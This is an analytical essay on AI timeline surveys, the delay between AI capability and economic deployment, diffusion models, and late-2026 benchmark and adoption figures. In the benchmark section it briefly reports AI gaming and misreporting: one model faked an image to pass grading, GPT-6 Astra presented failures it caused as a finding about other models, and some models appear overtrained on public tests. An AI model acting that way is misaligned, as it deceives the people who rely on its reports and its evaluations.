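Averaging the years themselves works much worse. Among the FAOL respondents who named years, the mean 50% date is about 780,000 years away. The data record "never" as 100 million years, so three such answers among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce that mean. The corresponding mean for HLMI is 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never". It looks as if a few people answered "never" for FAOL and nobody in this format did for HLMI, but a few answers out of 390 can't explain why the medians also differ.

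Older surveys had milder versions of this problem. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year up to 5000. The mean 50% date was 2081, later than the median of 2040, because respondents could pick years in the distant future but not in the past. Müller and Bostrom excluded answers of "never", which 4% of respondents gave for the 50% date and 16.5% gave for the 90% date. The median 90% date of 2075 therefore describes only the people who thought 90% was attainable.

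Averaging can even put the years in an impossible order. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems could collectively do 90% of the tasks that humans are paid to do, and when one broadly capable system could do the same. If one system can do these tasks, AI systems can collectively do them too, so the single system can't come first. The median answers are consistent with this, at 25 years for AI systems collectively and 32.5 for the single system. The mean answers are in the reverse order, at 65 and 61 years.

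Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method fails if anyone answers 0%, because that one answer makes the combined result 0%. An analyst can avoid this by raising very low answers to a minimum, such as 1% or 0.1%, and capping very high ones, but the result then depends heavily on the limits chosen.

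He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean, though he thinks it has a large effect on the results. Treating his dates as corrections of the published ones would be a mistake.

He is much more confident that the survey should show how far respondents disagree. The shaded band on the survey's charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average curve. It shows how precisely the survey measures the average, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

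### One date for tasks and occupations together

Adamczewski's comparison gives three points on each curve:

| Milestone | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by | How he merged the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | Mean, as AI Impacts does |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | Mean, as AI Impacts does |
| Both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | Median |

His rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published 2116, although he lists the same method.

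The combined row's 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% dates for both tasks and occupations. Pooling the answers and still taking the mean can't have caused this, because the mean of two curves always lies between them. In 2103, the HLMI curve is still below 80% and the FAOL curve is below 50%, so a pooled mean would be below 65%. The early 80% date must come from the switch to the median. The 50% date is less sensitive to that switch. Linear interpolation between the table's points puts the pooled mean at 50% in about 2080, not far from his 2073.

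He argues for combining the two partly because HLMI and FAOL should in principle get the same date. He also thinks one headline number will spread whatever the authors do, and that publishing two makes it easier for readers to choose the one they already believe (articles that cite the survey mostly report HLMI alone). He adds that AI Impacts already merges the two answer formats, although they give very different dates. An objection to merging HLMI with FAOL because their answers differ would therefore also apply to merging the formats.

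That last argument is good but not decisive. The two formats are by definition about the same event, so any difference between them must be an error, and averaging is a reasonable way to deal with errors that nobody can trace. But HLMI and FAOL may be different events, and if so, combining their dates is like averaging the dates for landing on the Moon and landing on Mars.

The combined date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. Without that step, the combined curve would lie closer to the HLMI curve. Equal weights are a sensible default, but they aren't based on evidence that the two questions are equally good.

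Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the combination. He grants that a purist might call researchers' opinion about the date undefined or unstable, rather than divided, because so much depends on how someone asks. A reader who wants to know when machines could do all human work can see that instability better from 2047 and 2116 together than from 2073.

### How much of the work machines must be able to do

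Older surveys use definitions that differ in strictness. They predate ChatGPT, so their dates are mainly of historical interest, but they can still show whether looser definitions produce earlier dates.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide the cleanest test because they asked the same people about several thresholds. In the summer of 2018, 164 people completed their survey. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could collectively do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. In these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. This makes the late dates for "every occupation" easier to understand, since most of the wait may be for a small remainder of very difficult work. However, respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order, so anyone who had just written "25 years" for 90% would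 naturally write a larger number for 99%.

The effect is much harder to find when different people answer about different thresholds. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) reused Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" definition to survey 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, respectively, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI gave a median of 2039.

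Walsh had suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards early dates. Its largest group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who work on that goal may be inclined to think it is close. The sample probably explains some of the difference, since Müller and Bostrom report a median of 2040 for the conference group but 2050 for a group of highly cited AI authors. Walsh's AI researchers still gave a date eleven years later than the highly cited group. Walsh's respondents had also just judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have brought to mind jobs that are hard to automate.

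Zhang and colleagues made the target easier in a different way, by requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than "every task better and more cheaply", but the 50% date was 2060. To compare it with the 2016 survey, they reanalyzed the earlier answers with their own averaging method, which uses the median shape and the median scale of the fitted gamma curves. That moved the 2016 survey's date from 2061 to 2058. The easier target should have got an earlier date, but in 2019 it got one two years later than the harder target had in 2016.

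Some people who had taken the 2016 survey also answered the "every task" question again in 2019. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The strict "every task" definition did therefore get a later date than the loose one in 2019, by 16 years. But different people answered the two versions, and the returning group was so small that its 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant.

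| Survey | Asked in | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh, AI researchers | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
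| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, returning respondents | 2019 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

People who see only one definition may pay little attention to its exact threshold and give the rough date they already have in mind for "human-level AI", whether the question says "most", "90%" or "every". Those who see several thresholds have to distinguish between them. If this is right, a survey meant to measure how much the last few percent of tasks affect the date has to show the same person more than one threshold.

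The thresholds are also less exact than they look. Müller and Bostrom regretted not saying whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most people work in. Suppose a country has 1,000 occupations and 60 of them employ more than half of its workers. Machines that mastered those 60 would meet the threshold if "most" refers to workers, but would fall 441 occupations short if it refers to occupations.

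Walsh's late dates have a different weakness, because they depend on the date he assumed for "after 2100". His respondents chose from a list of years ending with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and he interpolated between the options. The experts' median dates for a 90% probability, 2109 and 2118, are later than the last year listed.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mix the language of ability and use. They define transformative AI as AI that changes society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, which describes deployment. But they asked survey respondents when it would be feasible for AI systems to do the tasks. The 10-year date for half of all tasks is therefore a forecast of what machines could do by 2028. Respondents did not forecast how much of that work people would have handed over by then.

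## Estimating the delay between feasibility and use

A forecaster who expects machines to be capable of half of all paid tasks by 2028 still has to estimate how long people will take to hand those tasks over. The 69 years between the AI Impacts survey's two dates don't measure this delay, because both dates are answers to questions about feasibility. They would be the experts' estimate of the delay if full automation of labor (FAOL) required "not just capability but also economic deployment", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it. Any estimate of the delay has to come from evidence about costs, companies, laws and earlier technologies.

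She can get from a feasibility date to a deployment date in five steps:

1. Write down what the feasibility date already includes, and what share of which work will count as deployment.
2. Estimate when the machine will cost less than people for the companies that would use it.
3. Add any delay that holds up all of those companies at once, such as a regulator's approval.
4. Choose a speed and a ceiling for the spread from the first companies to the rest.
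5. Replace each single number with a range, and combine these ranges with the one for the feasibility date.

The first step prevents double counting. HLMI already requires machines to work more cheaply than people, so a forecaster who starts from an HLMI date shouldn't add the entire wait for falling prices. She may still need to add part of it, because a machine that is cheap for a chain of 500 shops can be too expensive for a single shop. The HLMI question also excludes the advantages of being human, so she has to account for any preference for human service at step 4.

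### Cost against wages

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the cost step to computer vision, software that interprets images. In a US government database of occupations, they found 420 tasks that such software might do. They asked people who knew the work how accurate it has to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the pay for the same work over five years, the assumed life of the system.

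One of the study's examples is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. That checking costs about $14,000 a year in wages, or roughly $95,000 over five years after adding benefits and discounting later years at 5%, as the study's full model does. The study's standard estimate for a system is $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. That comes to about $2.9 million over the same period, about 30 times the cost of the work the system would replace.

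Almost none of that money is spent on running the system. On the study's assumptions, computing costs about $48 a year per baker, while the engineering cost is the same for five bakers as for 5,000. A chain would need about 150 bakers to break even, excluding the cost of training images. Svanberg and colleagues call this size the minimum viable scale.

Most companies fall below it. In US businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs include at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% include one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks make up 1.6% of all compensation, and those worth automating make up 0.4%. The paper gives the second figure in each pair as 23% of the first, which is plausible because the rounded figures work out at 22% for jobs and 25% for pay. The paper's cost formula has a small error. It divides by 1.22 for each year, which makes computing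 18% cheaper annually instead of the stated 22%. Correcting this would hardly change the results, because computing is such a small part of the total cost.

Sharing one system among many companies changes the results far more. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also let companies buy a less accurate system and leave the remaining work to people. Both studies give the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating:

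| Who shares one system | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, each company builds its own | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. In their model, a small system saves 80% of the labor when sorting items into two classes, but only 35% when there are 500 classes. They find that partial automation has this advantage only for companies that build their own systems. When all companies share one system, full automation is the cheapest option in almost every case. The delay between feasibility and use therefore depends heavily on whether a vendor can sell the same product to thousands of companies.

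The same model shows why step 1 has to specify what the share measures, such as companies or pay. When each company builds its own system, more than 99.99% of companies automate nothing, yet 10.8% of the pay is worth automating because the few companies that do automate are very large.

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that shared systems will spread quickly. Vendors have to win over one customer at a time, and companies may refuse to share the data a system needs. In their simulation, significant automation comes within a decade if the scale of the typical system grows by 20% a year, and takes several decades if it grows by 5%.

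Falling costs can make up for a lack of scale. If a system costs R times as much as the labor it replaces, and its cost falls by a fraction g each year, the wait until it breaks even is

years = ln R / −ln(1 − g).

With an R of about 30, the bakery would have to wait 32 years if costs fell by 10% a year, 15 years at 20% and 5 years at 50%. A chain with 200 bakers might not have to wait at all. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers expect automation to come in two phases for this reason. Companies first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, and then progress slows because the rest require new business models or much lower costs.

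The study's prices date from around 2022 and 2023, and it assumes that most tasks need a customized system. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would make customization unnecessary, partly because they expected progress in those models to slow, which hasn't happened. Their cheapest scenario, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, is closer to a general model that works without customization. It raises the share of work worth automating from 23% to 49%. The rest of the work is spread over so many small employers that even a small team costs too much. The method is still useful, but the 23% figure is too old to use as a current estimate.

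### Delays that remain after the machine is cheaper

A company that would save money by automating still has to connect the new system to its records, other software and checks. Forecasters can measure this integration delay as the time from a product's release to its routine use. The delay is short when workers can install a tool themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it was one to four years for AI coding assistants to spread among software developers. The report expects integration to be harder for small and medium-sized companies, which employ 60% of the world's workers and often lack the necessary expertise and computing infrastructure.

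Regulation and liability add time in fields where mistakes are dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years before widespread use. Regulatory approval is only part of that delay, which also includes integration into clinics and the training of doctors. To separate the parts, an analyst would need the dates of application, approval and first routine use for each product. Delays due to liability are harder to date. Two useful signs are whether insurers will cover the machine's mistakes, and at what price, and whether the law requires a named professional to sign the result, since the tax office, for example, can't hold a bookkeeping program accountable.

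Existing equipment also delays adoption. A company that owns a working machine has already spent the purchase price, so it compares the full cost of a new machine with only the running cost of the old one. If equipment lasts 20 years and companies replace it only when it wears out, about 5% of it turns over each year. Even if every buyer chose the new technology from the first day, half of the old machines would still be in place after ten years. Forecasters can estimate this delay fairly directly from data on the age and service life of equipment.

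Rapid progress can make companies wait longer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding when to commit to an AI system it can't easily abandon. Faster improvement makes AI more valuable in general, but the company may also lose more by locking itself into this year's design. It can then be sensible to run small trials and postpone the large purchase. Outside observers can't distinguish this delay from indecision.

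Adoption can also fail after an organization buys the system. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on Everett Rogers's research on how innovations spread, which found that most failures come during and after implementation rather than at the decision to adopt. Sales figures will therefore overstate deployment. A better measure of reorganization is the share of buyers who still use the system two or three years later and have changed who does what.

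Customers' preference for human service affects how widely machines are eventually adopted more than how quickly. The cleanest way to measure this preference is to offer customers a person and a machine at the same price and quality, and then raise the price of the person. If 15% of a bookkeeping firm's clients still choose a person at twice the price, machines can serve at most 85% of its clients until tastes or prices change. Asking people what they would choose is easier but less reliable, because they don't have to pay for the option they name.

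These delays overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them up. If approval takes three years and integration takes two, a company that prepares its records while the regulator deliberates waits three years, not five.

### The diffusion curve

Companies differ in size, wages, equipment and caution, so they don't all switch in the same year. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

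share(t) = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here c is the ceiling, k is the speed, and t₀ is the year when the share reaches half of the ceiling. Growth is slow at first, when few companies have a neighbor to copy, and slow again at the end, when only the most reluctant remain.

Suppose the ceiling is 100%. The odds of adoption, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't, then grow by a constant factor each year, and their logarithm rises by k. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore

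ln 81 / k ≈ 4.39 / k.

At k = 0.2 this takes about 22 years, and at k = 0.5 about 9 years.

Two observations are enough to estimate k if the ceiling is known. In the invented bookkeeping timeline, machines kept the books of 5% of small companies in year 6 and 50% in year 13. The odds rose from 1:19 to 1:1 in seven years, so k is ln 19 / 7, or about 0.42. On the same curve, machines reach 90% in about year 18 and 99% in about year 24. The curve never reaches 100%, so we can't use it to estimate when the last company will stop paying a bookkeeper.

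Early on, nobody knows the share of companies at which adoption will level off. While few companies use a technology, its adoption curve is almost purely exponential whatever that ceiling is, so a technology that will level off at 30% of companies looks much like one that will reach 100%. A forecaster with data only from the first few percent of adoption should try several ceilings.

The share of work that machines can do is usually rising at the same time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI could do by the fraction of those that companies have automated. With long-run values of 60% and 80%, machines do 48% of all tasks. But Chen's 60% already excludes work that the law reserves for people, which is a limit on deployment, so subtracting legal barriers from that figure would count them twice.

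Chen also sets k at 2.0, which would take adoption from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a little over two years. Chen uses this value in every scenario, including the slowest, to reflect that integration and checking keep companies from adopting AI instantly. But Chen's list of parameters cites no data for it, so it can't be treated as a measured speed.

### How long earlier technologies took

Factory electrification is the classic case. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and reached about half only around 1920. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate (k) of about 0.14 per year, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 31 years.

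Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. They were built around a single steam engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, and replacing it with one large electric motor saved little. Owners gained much more by giving each machine its own motor and laying out the factory to suit the flow of work, but this often meant waiting until they needed a new factory anyway.

Telephone switching shows that a single company can take just as long. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, study how AT&T replaced its operators. Inventors had developed automatic switches by about 1890, but AT&T began installing them only in the late 1910s. It had converted over half of the US network by 1940 and finished nearly a century after the invention. The operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, so the company had to change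 much more than the switchboard. Automatic switching also paid off only in large markets at first, just as a vision system pays off only for a large bakery.

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in US factories | First central power stations, early 1880s | Half of mechanical power, about 1920 | About 40 |
| Automatic telephone switching | Invention, about 1890 | Over half of the US network, 1940 | About 50 |
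| Electricity on farms | Electrification of cities | Farm households | Over 30 |
| 15 technologies in 166 countries | Invention | First adoption in a country | 45 on average |

The figure for farms comes from Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic also reports that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The last row is from Comin and Hobijn (2010), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The 45-year average is therefore probably too long for a technology that arrives today.

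These numbers all start from an invention or a first installation, when the technology was often still worse or more expensive than what it replaced. Part of the 50 years for telephone switching, for example, was a wait for better switches. The lag after HLMI starts only when machines are better and cheaper, so the historical figures are too long as estimates of it. Comin and Hobijn's average has a second problem, since it stops when a country first adopts a technology, which can be long before most people there use it.

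A forecaster who needs dates for several countries can model the gap between each country and the leaders. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) assumes that a country importing its AI closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year, and that this fraction depends on factors such as openness to trade and workers' skills. At 10% a year, half of the gap closes in about seven years if the leaders make no further progress. The country stays behind for as long as the leaders keep improving.

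### Adding an uncertain lag to an uncertain date

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that machines will be able to do some kind of work in 2030, 40% for 2040 and 30% for 2060. She thinks the lag until they do most of it will be 5 years (30%), 15 years (40%) or 30 years (30%). If the lag doesn't depend on the feasibility date, she multiplies the probabilities for each of the nine combinations:

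| | 5-year lag (30%) | 15-year lag (40%) | 30-year lag (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in 2030 (30%) | 2035 (9%) | 2045 (12%) | 2060 (9%) |
| Feasible in 2040 (40%) | 2045 (12%) | 2055 (16%) | 2070 (12%) |
| Feasible in 2060 (30%) | 2065 (9%) | 2075 (12%) | 2090 (9%) |

Adding up the cells from the earliest date gives 33% by 2045, 49% by 2055 and 58% by 2060, so her median deployment year is 2060. Adding her two medians, 2040 and 15 years, would have given 2055, which is too early because both of her distributions have a long tail of late outcomes. With full curves instead of three points, a computer can draw a random feasibility year and a random lag, add them, and repeat this thousands of times.

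The lag may well depend on the feasibility date. It could be long if machines become capable early, because companies and regulators will have had little time to prepare, and short if they become capable late, because much of the digital groundwork will be in place. In the extreme case where feasibility in 2030 always comes with a lag of 30 years, 2040 with 15 and 2060 with 5, deployment comes in 2060, 2055 or 2065. The probabilities for each feasibility date and each lag are the same as before, and the median is still 2060, but the range shrinks from 55 years to 10. The opposite pairing, in which whatever slows research also slows adoption, gives 2035, 2055 or 2090.

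She should also allow for deployment never happening. If she gives a 10% chance that the law will permanently reserve the work for people, every cumulative probability falls by a tenth. The 58% for 2060 becomes 52%, and the curve levels off at 90%.

### Waiting for the last of 800 occupations

The lag is much longer when the target is every occupation. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose machines become able to do all 800 occupations in an economy on the same day, and employers automate each one after a random delay. The delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten years, which means that an occupation not yet automated has the same chance of automation every year, however much time has passed.

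After t years, the expected share of automated occupations is 1 − e^(−t/10). It reaches 90% after 10 × ln 10, or about 23 years. For the last occupation, one can add up the waits between one automation and the next. With 800 occupations left, the next one falls after 10/800 of a year on average. With two left it takes five years, and the final one takes ten. The total is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/800) ≈ 73 years.

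The last 80 occupations take about 50 of the 73 years, although they are no harder to automate than the others and come last only by chance. If a single occupation kept its human workers for good, the date for "every occupation" would never arrive, while the 90% date would hardly change.

These 73 years are close to the 69-year gap in the survey only by coincidence. An average wait of five years would have given 36 years.

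Real lags are correlated because occupations share regulators, software vendors and recessions. If the 800 occupations form 20 groups, and all the occupations in a group switch together, the last group switches after 36 years on average, compared with 73 years for the last occupation when lags are independent. The average time for 90% of occupations to switch falls only from 23 years to 21. If one common obstacle held up every occupation, all 800 would switch together, after ten years on average.

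AI could also remove some of the obstacles itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Suppose the average remaining wait drops from ten years to two once ten years have passed. The last occupation is then automated after about 22 or 23 years, and 90% of occupations are automated in less than 13. A forecast for "every occupation" is therefore far more sensitive to this possibility than a forecast for most occupations.

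### Whether capable AI would speed up its own adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the obstacles to deployment to remain. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor divide the path from research to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with them, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the later stages depend on how quickly people change their behavior and how quickly organizations, most of them not AI companies, find new business models.

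*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the consequences of not modernizing it. A better computer doesn't fix that, because the obstacle is the institution that would have to buy and approve it.

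Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had then. That counts against Hinton's forecast, but it doesn't show slow adoption, since the hospital adopted the technology eagerly. More likely, the software does parts of the job and the hospital still needs people for the rest.

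Narayanan and Kapoor's example of slow learning also shows how quickly a product change can increase use. They note that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically.

Those who expect rapid adoption think capable AI could do this on a much larger scale. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson counts the tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning roughly that organizations would profit from handing them over and could finish the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year. In his model, partial automation speeds up research and investment, which brings further automation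 sooner.

Because Davidson's standard is that AI can "readily" do a task, a task that meets it has already passed the cost step and most of the integration step. The remaining lag is therefore short by definition. The date when AI can readily do a task should be later than the date when AI can do it in a test, so a forecaster who starts from Davidson's date should add a smaller lag than one who starts from the test date.

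The economist Jakub Growiec argues that competition will keep the delay short. A company that keeps a human chief executive can lose its customers to a fully automated rival, so caution doesn't preserve the human role for long. Growiec accepts that high initial costs and legal constraints could cause some delay, but he doubts that a preference for human service would.

His argument is strongest when machines can run nearly the whole company, and much weaker for single tasks. Svanberg and colleagues point out that vision tasks make up too little of most companies' costs for automating them to give much of an advantage. A bakery that checks its flour by eye won't lose customers to one that uses a camera. Competition also depends on new companies being able to enter the market. A fully automated law firm can't take clients from its rivals if the courts don't let it practice.

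Narayanan and Kapoor argue, against the idea of self-accelerating AI, that a system can't overcome external limits by improving its own design. This is convincing for limits that depend on permission, since a more intelligent machine still isn't entitled to sign a tax return. It is less convincing for labor. Much of the delay in the historical cases came from the work of redesigning factories, rewiring exchanges and retraining staff. Machines that can do every task could do this work themselves, which electric motors could not.

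They also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want societies to keep control over how quickly AI enters important work, and their forecast of slow adoption partly depends on societies doing so. A government that feared falling behind a rival could choose faster adoption. Test scores can't show whether the forecast is right, because it depends partly on these political choices.

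The lag after HLMI should be shorter than the lag for a task that machines learn to do today, because HLMI could also do the integration and reorganization. Getting legal permission and replacing buildings and equipment would still take time, although machines could speed up the construction. Few delays would remain for unlicensed computer work in a competitive industry, so a k of 0.5 or more seems reasonable. For surgery or air traffic control, the slow historical speeds are a better starting point. A single k for the whole economy would hide this difference, so a forecaster should estimate each group separately and then add up the work that machines are doing in each.

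## Measuring how far use trails ability today

A forecaster can check her estimates by measuring how much work AI can do now and how much it already does. Many figures are available for late 2026, but most measure different things. Subtracting the share of firms that use AI from a score on a test of office work, for example, gives a meaningless result. A usable baseline needs a test of one kind of work and a measure of how much AI is used for that work, both from about the same month.

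### What the ability tests show

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to paid work than most tests. It gives AI agents (models that work on their own with software tools) 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the online marketplace Upwork, including animations, floor plans, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

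The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November as 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has doubled about four times in roughly a year and can double only once more before reaching the 100% maximum.

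Some of that rise comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a larger budget and a second agent to criticize their drafts. The newer scores are better measures of ability, but the trend since launch exaggerates how quickly the models themselves improved.

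A 41% pass rate also doesn't make the machine the cheaper choice for 41% of projects, because a client can't tell in advance which ones will pass. Suppose she tries the machine first and hires a freelancer for $200 if it fails. She saves the $200 in 41.3% of cases, so the attempt pays off only if the machine and the checking together cost less than

0.413 × $200 ≈ $83.

At Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8%, the limit would have been about $32, but the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project.

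RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to judge. It also depends on human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. Its average score was about right for those models, but it scored two newer models 2.3 and 2.9 times as high as human graders did. One model had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file. Forecasters should therefore check who graded each score before comparing them.

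GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine large US industries. Professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's. The best model won or tied 74% of the time in February 2026. Scores on the public tasks have since reached the mid-80s, but Mercor, a company that makes AI tests, reports much lower scores on its own extension of the test. Opus 5 drops from 85.6% to 62.9%, and Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%. Of the five models Mercor lists, Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extension. Some models may have been trained too heavily on the public tasks or similar ones, since harder tasks alone would probably have lowered all the scores without changing the order so much.

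In both RLI and GDPval, the agent receives a complete set of instructions and can't ask questions. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time delegating and checking work.

Epoch AI, a research organization, ran a messier test based on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.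 According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026), these two newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

A lower standard gives a higher estimate of what AI can do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports that AI can complete 50% to 75% of the tasks without edits. But an answer could count as "minimally sufficient" without matching good professional work, and the researchers included only tasks that a language model could attempt.

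Forecasters also use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the longest task it completes at a given success rate, often 50%. This measure works fairly well for coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for models. It fails on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), where the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success doesn't fall as human working time rises. Agents can finish some work in minutes that takes people hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. An eight-hour time horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work for an architect.

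### Why the adoption figures disagree

Adoption figures cover different groups and set different thresholds for how much use counts as adoption. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) and a US Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

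| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | People who have adopted generative AI | Close to 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

More companies appear to profit from AI than use it, partly because the two surveys cover different companies. The Census Bureau counts US businesses of all sizes, most of them tiny, and a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. McKinsey's sample isn't meant to represent all those small firms. McKinsey also counts any effect on profit, even a tenth of a percent.

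Such figures can differ widely even when they all describe the same place. In a hypothetical town with 100 firms and 2,000 employees, 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 have 155 each. All 10 large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI.

- 25% of firms use AI.
- 81% of employees work for a firm that uses AI (1,625 of 2,000).
- 16% of employees use it daily (320 of 2,000).
- 4% of all working time goes to tasks that machines now do, if each daily user has handed over a quarter of her work.

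The first figure matches the Census Bureau's, and the third matches Gallup's. The fourth depends on an assumption because neither survey measures it, but it is the relevant figure for a forecast that "machines do half of the work". If the daily users had handed over only a twentieth of their work, the fourth figure would be 0.8% and the other three would stay the same.

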